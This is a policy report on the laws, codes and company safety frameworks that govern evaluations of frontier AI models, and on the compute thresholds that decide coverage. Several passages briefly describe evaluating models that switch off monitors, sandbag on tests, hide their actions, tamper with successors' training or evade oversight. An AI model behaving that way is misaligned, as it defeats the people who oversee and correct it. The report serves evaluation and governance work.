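# Safety Frameworks and Regulations That Shape Frontier AI Evaluation Programs

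## The laws, codes and company policies that call for evaluations

A frontier AI evaluation program tests a company's most capable AI models for abilities and behaviour that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. Developers run most of these tests before releasing a model and repeat some later. The results help developers decide whether to release the model and what safeguards it needs, such as training it to refuse certain requests or limiting who may use it.

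OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers began these evaluations under their own policies. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to conduct them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that instead mostly require a developer to publish its own testing method and follow it.

### Four kinds of test

"Evaluation" covers several kinds of test, and they answer different questions.

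A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful when testers try hard to make it. For example, testers might connect the model to a practice computer network, closed off from the internet, and count the machines it breaks into. They improve the prompts, add tools and allow more computing time, a process called elicitation, because a model that fails when testers make little effort may still succeed for a determined user.

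A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. For example, testers might give the model routine office work in a simulated company where a monitoring program slows the job down. They run the scenario a few hundred times and count how often the model switches the monitor off.

Safeguard evaluations test the protections around a model. For example, people skilled at tricking chatbots might get forty hours to try to extract a toxin recipe from a version that the developer has trained to refuse such requests.

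A human uplift study measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers split novices at random into two groups, give both the same harmless laboratory task, and let only one group use the model. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed with a search engine alone, the uplift is ten percentage points.

A result from one kind of evaluation cannot replace a result from another. A model may answer expert questions on virology and still give little help to a novice whose main difficulty is the lab work. Strong safeguards can justify releasing a capable model to the public, but they offer no protection once someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and removes its refusals. A model that rarely misbehaves on its own may still do a great deal of damage at the request of a malicious user.

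California's statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), touches on all four kinds of test, though legislators have not sorted tests this way. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" in creating a weapon, which concerns uplift. A developer must describe how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. It must also describe how it manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" inside the company, which partly concerns propensity. An evaluation team that ran only capability tests would struggle to address all of these points.

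### From voluntary policies to statutes

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both are safety frameworks, which are written policies on how a company assesses and limits severe risks. Both tied the safeguards a model would need to its test results, but nobody outside the companies could enforce either policy.

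In May 2024 the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments turned the practice into a common pledge. Companies that signed promised to publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and industry schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatory companies. It places the Seoul pledge among the lightest of the nine. The pledge is probably light because officials negotiated it with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

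The EU enacted its AI Act a month later. Its duties for the most capable models are broad, and legislators left the detail to a code of practice because the technology was so young. That code appeared in July 2025, weeks before the duties began to apply. Its Safety and Security chapter (from here on, "the Code") is the part relevant to evaluations.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. He signed a less strict bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what lawmakers left out the second time: a mandatory ability to shut a model down fully, duties that applied before training began, yearly audits by independent assessors, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They also cut back what developers had to disclose about their testing. The remaining requirements were close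 to existing company practice, but SB 53 made them compulsory for large companies. In the bill's findings, the legislature describes safety frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, but says that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient".

New York's law began as a stricter bill than California's but is now nearly the same. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety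 and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole article and drops the prohibition. Most of its provisions follow California's almost word for word, including the finding about voluntary frameworks, so comparisons published in 2025 are out of date on most points.

Illinois was the third state to enact an AI safety law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which identifies a yearly audit by an independent third party as the law's main novelty. California had dropped that idea less than a year before.

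CSIS concludes from this record that the heaviest proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That is broadly right, though CSIS treats the Illinois audit as more than the law requires. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for an "independent audit of compliance" with its provisions on safety frameworks and reports. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its procedures and does not have to test any models, whereas CSIS describes a mandatory third-party evaluation of models.

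As of June 2026, there was no equivalent federal statute. That month the White House issued an executive order that, according to CSIS, sets up only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release.

### The instruments and their dates

| Instrument | Issued by | Legal force | Binds from | Position on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Individual developers, from 2023 | Voluntary at first; state law now makes large developers follow them | Date set by each company; in California, 1 January 2026 | Tests of the company's own choosing |
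| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 20 AI companies | Voluntary | May 2024 | Encourages tests |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | European Union | Binding law | 2 August 2025; EU enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Requires tests |
| The Code (Safety and Security chapter) | European Union, July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with Article 55 | 2 August 2025, for signatories | Requires tests and sets out how to run them |
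| SB 53 | California | Statute | 1 January 2026 | Requires disclosure of tests and adherence to the published framework |
| RAISE Act, as amended | New York | Statute | 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Statute | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly compliance audit |
| Executive order on access before release | US President, June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | June 2026 | Encourages government testing |

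Several of these dates are easy to get wrong. SB 53 applies to developers from 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). CSIS gives January 2027, but in the statute that is when the state's own annual reports begin. New York's original bill would have taken effect ninety days after becoming law, but the amendment changed the date to 1 January 2027.

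In Illinois, the duty to publish a safety framework starts on 1 January 2028, but the duty to publish a transparency report, the public document that accompanies a new model, has no delayed date. Read literally, the law requires a large developer in 2027 to summarise the assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This probably matters little in practice, because such a developer will already have published a framework for California.

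In autumn 2026, an evaluation team must satisfy two sets of binding rules, the EU's and California's, with New York's and Illinois's soon to follow.

### The EU duty, and what signing the Code changes

*Article 55* of the AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art". These are the models the EU classes as most capable, including those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a model or try to make it misbehave, and the provider must document that testing. The explanatory text in *Recital 114* adds that evaluations should take place in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that the testing may be internal or external.

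A provider in this class therefore breaks the law if it releases a model without evaluating it, regardless of its own policy. But Article 55 doesn't specify a protocol or benchmark, so a team can't tell from the Article alone how much testing is enough.

The Code fills much of that gap by committing signatories to evaluate their models for a listed set of risks and to give evaluators adequate access, information, time, computing power and staff. Access may extend to versions of the model with most of the refusals removed, and the Code recommends at least twenty business days for the evaluation. Before placing a model on the EU market, signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report with the results and a justification for accepting the remaining risk.

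Signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, which gives them a recognised way to demonstrate compliance and a detailed list of what officials expect to see. The underlying legal duty still comes from Article 55.

Meta declined to sign the Code, but it has the same duty to evaluate as the signatories. Article 55 requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". In practice, Meta can choose its own evaluation methods but must explain every choice and persuade the Commission that the methods meet the Article's standard. Officials will probably compare those methods with the Code, so a non-signatory whose tests fall well short of it would find it hard to persuade them.

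According to CSIS, companies objected that the Code's provisions on external evaluators (qualified testers independent of the developer) went beyond what the Act requires. The Act only allows for outside testing, whereas the Code makes it the default, with exceptions.

### The state laws: publish a method and follow it

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer (broadly, one with revenue above $500 million) to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer sets these thresholds itself, and the list doesn't specify a test, a number of attempts or a result that would bar release.

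When the company deploys a new frontier model, its transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A smaller frontier developer must produce only a basic report, which need not include test results. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to have run a test it never ran would violate this rule even if no law required the test.

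Suppose one developer promises in its framework to run an uplift study with human novices before each major release, while another promises only to run a set of written biology questions. In California, the first developer would break the law and risk a civil penalty if it skipped its study, while the second could comply by running the questions. In the EU, the second developer would also have to defend those questions as state of the art, and it would probably fail.

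New York requires somewhat more than California. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while in California it need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. How much this difference in wording matters will depend on a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules under the Act.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents California's design as a response to a dilemma in which early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave the public exposed. The report argues that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state should let them design their own practices, make them disclose the evidence, and have public bodies verify it. This is reasonable in a field where a good test can be obsolete within a year. However, the statute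 looks weaker on verification. The California Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, but the reporting provisions do not empower it to rerun a test. The report concedes part of this point, stating that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

The more serious worry is that a company takes on more legal risk when it promises more in its framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise less. However, SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so outsiders would at least see if it weakened its commitments. Whether this is enough depends on whether they can tell a weak testing method from a strong one by reading a summary.

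Before California's law, only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites. Some firms may have tested more than they disclosed, but the figure suggests that a rule requiring each company to follow its own method would have required little of several of them.

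The two designs also overlap. Signatories of the Code write their own safety frameworks, and the state laws require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company under both regimes therefore needs to take as much care with the wording of its framework as with its tests. If it publishes one framework for both the EU and California, California's Attorney General can enforce a testing commitment that was drafted to satisfy the AI Office.

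## Which developers and models the rules cover

Whether these rules cover a company depends mainly on how much computation went into training its models. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, and apply most of their requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

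### The EU threshold and its exceptions

Under the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, can exempt a model above the threshold or designate one below it as having systemic risk.

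A provider that wants an exemption must show in its *Article 52* notification that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk, for example because it is less capable than the leading models. An evaluation team would supply much of that evidence, such as results on the same tests for the provider's model and its strongest competitors. The argument should get easier for models just above the threshold, because the leading models keep improving while the threshold stays the same.

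A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its request for an exemption. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it refuses, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold, so a team that put off its evaluations while waiting could have been in breach the whole time.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria in an annex that it can update. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Act's open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk.

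### The state threshold and the revenue test

The state laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to bring a company under California's law, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must report critical safety incidents, but they don't have to publish a safety framework or any test results. Whether the law covers a company's evaluations therefore depends largely on its revenue.

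The revenue figure covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates. A laboratory with no sales of its own therefore counts as a large developer from the start if it belongs to a large technology group. An independent start-up that trains a model well above 10^26 FLOP would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passes the threshold, even if it had raised billions from investors.

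An October analysis of SB 53 by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the two thresholds as a way to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies. The thresholds do spare smaller companies, but revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford compliance than to how dangerous its model is.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add a spending test for its top tier of developers. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by Amuse on X that criticizes parts of the bill, these developers would need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The top tier would therefore still leave out a start-up with heavy spending and few sales.

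According to the National Law Review, New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts qualifying academic research. The geographic limit probably excludes very few models. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect includes every major developer.

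### Counting the compute

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those it uses to process a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

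Take a hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly five times the EU threshold but less than half the states' threshold. If the developer stops training there and releases the model in Europe, it must evaluate the model under EU law, and the state laws do not apply.

Suppose the developer then spends another 6 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. The total rises to 1.08 × 10^26, and the state laws apply too, because their definition counts compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. A developer that checks its compute only at the end of the first run could therefore miss when it becomes subject to three more laws.

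The total in this example is only 8% above the state threshold, so whether the state laws apply also depends on which compute the developer counts. During reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts before training adjusts it. If generating them took a quarter of that stage's compute, a developer who left it out would calculate a total of 9.3 × 10^25 and conclude that the state laws did not apply. The state definitions don't cover this detail, but the omission would be hard to defend because reinforcement learning can't happen without the attempts.

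*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that large parts of the development process would escape oversight if the rules let developers leave out repeated computation or model versions they trained and then abandoned. The paper accepts reasonable estimates, since exact counts are often impractical.

The paper also notes that the Commission supported counting the teacher models used in distillation, where a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. New York's original bill also covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendment removed that provision, according to Maldonado's Center for Data Innovation article, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A small distilled model might therefore exceed the EU threshold because of its teacher while staying far below the states' thresholds.

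A developer needs to record how it reached its figure. The EU notification must include the estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. For New York, the National Law Review recommends a coverage memorandum that sets out the computing assumptions, affiliate revenue, links to the state and any exceptions.

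### Modifying someone else's model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The Commission generally presumes that it is when the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that the Commission will assess significance case by case, so the one-third threshold is only a guide.

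The state laws have no one-third rule. They define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. The most natural reading is that a company must use that much compute itself, without counting the original developer's. On that reading, the laws would apply as follows to a company modifying a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

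| Compute spent on the modification | Share of the original | New provider in the EU? | Frontier developer in the states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 10% | No | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | No |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 60% | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than any of these thresholds, so most companies that adapt a model have none of these duties. This also leaves a gap, because a company could remove a model's refusals with very little compute.

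A company often can't tell how much compute went into the model it is modifying. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a fixed figure for such cases, one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For the 4.8 × 10^25 model in the earlier example, one-third of the true total would be 1.6 × 10^25, nearly five times the fixed figure. A company planning a large modification therefore has reason to ask the original developer for the actual compute figure first.

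A company can also become a provider without changing the model. If the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product there, the second company becomes the provider.

### Training runs and models used inside the company

Some duties start well before release. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Act's reasoning, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing resources in advance. The hypothetical model above would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 8.3 trillion of its 40 trillion tokens. A developer that had already reserved the chips for the full run would have known before training began that the model would cross the threshold, so its two weeks would already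 have started.

The state laws apply from the start of training if the developer intends to exceed 10^26 FLOP. The developer in the example therefore became a frontier developer on the first day of its first run if it had already planned the reinforcement learning, or later if it decided on that stage later. Budgets and internal plans would be the obvious evidence of its intent.

The two systems differ most over models that a company never releases. The state laws require a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must report on that risk periodically. The developer doesn't have to issue a transparency report for an unreleased model, because that duty begins with deployment. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* summarises deployment as making the model available to a third party.

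The EU position is less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. However, the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if it is used internally in processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The rules would therefore cover a model that handles customers' insurance claims, even if no customer could use it directly, but probably not one that only runs experiments in a laboratory.

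An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's public products is harder to classify. The company could call that coding development work, while the Commission could call it essential to providing the products. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, a developer that relies on the research exception for a heavily used internal model is taking a legal risk.

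### Is compute a good trigger?

Critics of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, argued that a fixed threshold would eventually catch routine development and miss smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Maldonado makes a similar argument against the current laws. The 10^26 figure comes from a 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to reach it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

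The projection is less alarming because it counts models, and one large developer may release many of them under a single framework. The revenue test also protects small developers from most of the duties. Models that fall below the threshold are a bigger problem, because distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one with a fraction of the compute. Training compute is also a poor measure of what reasoning models can do, since they use much of their computation after training, when they answer questions.

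A large developer that distils its own frontier model still has to follow its framework, but it may not have to publish a transparency report for the smaller model. The state laws may not cover an outside company that does the distilling at all if it has never trained a frontier model. The first gap is partly an argument for regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating individual models, an approach the Carnegie Endowment (2025) set out in a June essay. The revenue test already partly takes this approach, but it doesn't extend the laws to the outside company.

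The main argument for using compute as the threshold is practical. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that compute is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and that it correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. A developer can also estimate it before running any tests. Maldonado would prefer a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write and regularly update. But the threshold is meant to decide who has to test their models, and applying that definition would itself require testing.

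*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) sensibly proposes using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, since it doesn't track every risk. Regulators then need a way to correct the filter's mistakes. In the EU, the Commission can exempt a model above the threshold, designate one below it, or change the threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to adopt them. The Commission could therefore bring a small but unusually dangerous model under the EU rules by its own decision, while California would need to amend its law.

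The June 2026 US executive order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models the government's voluntary pre-release reviews cover. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, objects that developers can't tell whether a review will apply to them. She proposes a public compute or capability screen alongside classified tests, much as export rules publish technical limits while agencies keep their assessment methods secret. Developers could then check for themselves whether they are covered, which is the main advantage of a compute threshold.

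Two reports from late 2026 bear on how California should proceed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies the rules should cover among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years, so it treats coverage as unsettled even though the statute already sets numerical thresholds. In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) supports mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. His reasoning is also a good argument for revisiting the compute threshold regularly, since a fixed number is itself a prescriptive rule.

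## How company safety frameworks turn capability thresholds into evaluations

Training compute determines which developers the rules cover, but the tests those developers run come mostly from their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) build theirs around capability thresholds. A threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company commits to certain safeguards once a model has that ability, so evaluators have to find out whether it does.

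### From a harm to a decision

A company starts by identifying a harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Staff then write a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI model could help cause that harm. For example, a group with some biology training might try to spread a disease but fail because nobody in it can work out why its experiments go wrong. A model that could solve those problems would remove the obstacle, so the company sets its threshold at that ability.

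Evaluators can't directly test whether a model could help novices make a weapon, because the test would involve helping them make one. They instead use substitutes, such as written questions about failed experiments or a harmless laboratory task with similar steps. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and also check whether a model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. Every substitute omits part of the real task, such as the lab work in the case of written questions.

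The company also needs a warning level below the threshold, because models improve between assessments. Suppose it judges that a score of 80% on a set of laboratory problems indicates the dangerous ability, and scores have been rising by up to 15 points between assessments. A model that scores 70% today could have a successor above 80% before the next assessment. A warning level of 65% gives the company one full assessment cycle to prepare. If testers think a determined attacker could raise the model's score by another 5 points with better tools, the warning level should be 60%.

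The 80% is the least well-supported number in this calculation. Experts have to estimate it because nobody has run an experiment linking a test score to a successful attack.

Anthropic's 2023 policy fixed the safety margin in advance, calling for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer and could not predict one with confidence. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The next version of the policy replaced the fixed numbers with a general requirement to match the effort an adversary would make.

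Once evaluators have a result, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The three companies vary widely in how precisely they specify who decides.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 when it can stand in for a world-leading specialist. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes that is trying to develop a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. Without the model, the team would have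 to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred experts.

Another threshold covers misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It applies when people rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act on its own and to hide what it is doing. For now, Anthropic expects this to matter most inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

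The remaining threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled only if a single year brings that much.

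The policy doesn't specify which tests decide whether a model has crossed any of these lines. Anthropic's explanation is that AI is developing too fast to settle this in advance. An evaluation team therefore has to work out the tests from the wording:

- CB-1 points to uplift studies with novices.
- CB-2 is much harder to test that way, because the company would have to recruit several well-funded expert teams. It will probably rely on specialists who judge the model's work.
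- The misalignment threshold depends partly on how the company uses the model, so evaluators need a record of its access and permissions as well as propensity tests.
- The research threshold calls for data on the company's own progress over several model generations.

A model at CB-1 must have Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (smaller models that screen conversations for dangerous content), access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the safeguards, and security for the weights. At CB-2, Anthropic extends those protections to more uses of the model and advises policymakers on the most worrying threats. For misalignment, it promises to report on its models' capabilities, their behaviour and its own monitoring. At the research threshold, it plans, among other measures, to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble.

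The policy also lists stricter measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt alone. At CB-2, for example, it recommends protecting model weights to roughly the fourth security level defined by the research organisation RAND.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it when the case rests largely on the risks that rivals' models already pose.

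Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company can still test for them, but no result would trigger any action under the policy. This gap is surprising because cybersecurity was the first area in which OpenAI placed a model at its highest level.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat.

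OpenAI begins with automated evaluations. For each one, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

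The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The group also considers how sound the tests were, so a score above the chosen level doesn't automatically mean the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

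Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet defined adequate safeguards for Critical models, so the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has.

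OpenAI also lists abilities it is studying but has not set a threshold for, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If evaluators find sandbagging, they must either overcome it or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. Nuclear weapons are also on this list because OpenAI can't study them properly without classified information.

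Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion as a tracked risk, but OpenAI returned to the subject in a separate document, published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An evaluator who worked only from the Preparedness Framework would therefore miss harmful manipulation. Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments in separate documents, so its evaluators need to check those documents as well as its safety framework.

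### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets Critical Capability Levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine learning research. It also introduces lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out their undermining human control.

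Google's misuse levels depend on expected harm. A model reaches the CBRN level, for example, when its help to groups with low to medium resources leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1% to 3%, the additional expected harm is 2% of 10,000, or 200 deaths a year. An uplift study can measure how much the model helps someone who is already trying, but not how many people will try, so Google's evaluators also need an estimate of the threat.

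Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" intended to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model triggers one, staff and experts assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but it may instead change the alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. Changing the threshold is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but a company in a hurry could also do it to dismiss a valid warning, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

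To evaluate a model's machine learning research capabilities, Google may also use evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own work. It reasons that attackers might try harder than Google to get weapons advice out of a model, but are unlikely to try harder than Google to automate AI research.

A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse levels, Google requires the safety case before external release, and for machine learning research levels, it also requires one before high-risk internal use. Each critical level has a recommended security level for the model weights.

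The framework leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The criticism is fair because the section is one short paragraph that doesn't identify who could stop a release.

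| Risk | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps people with basic training (CB-1); replaces a world-leading specialist (CB-2) | Helps novices create known threats (High); helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or does all the work itself (Critical) | Help to groups with low to medium resources adds severe expected harm |
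| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws (High); does so with new flaws across many hardened critical systems (Critical) | Help with high-impact attacks adds severe expected harm |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Exploratory threshold |
| AI research | Replaces all research staff, or progress doubles in speed | Works like a mid-career assistant for every researcher (High); a superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 (Critical) | Progress accelerates substantially, or AI can replace any team working on AI capabilities |
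| Loss of control | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Under study, no threshold | Stealth and situational awareness |

The differences matter most for AI research. Suppose automation doubled the speed of AI progress at all three companies and kept it there. Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, and Google DeepMind probably would have too. OpenAI would still be well short of the fivefold speed-up in its Critical definition, so it wouldn't have to halt development unless it also had a superhuman research agent. "Threshold not reached" therefore may not mean the same thing in each company's published findings.

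### The other companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies as they stood in December 2025. Four of the larger companies outside the leading three take quite different approaches.

| Company | Main risks covered | How it judges a model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Asks whether the model would uniquely enable a specific catastrophic scenario |
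| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Relies heavily on numerical benchmarks |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Assigns a qualitative level from low to critical |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Checks whether evaluations show a critical capability |

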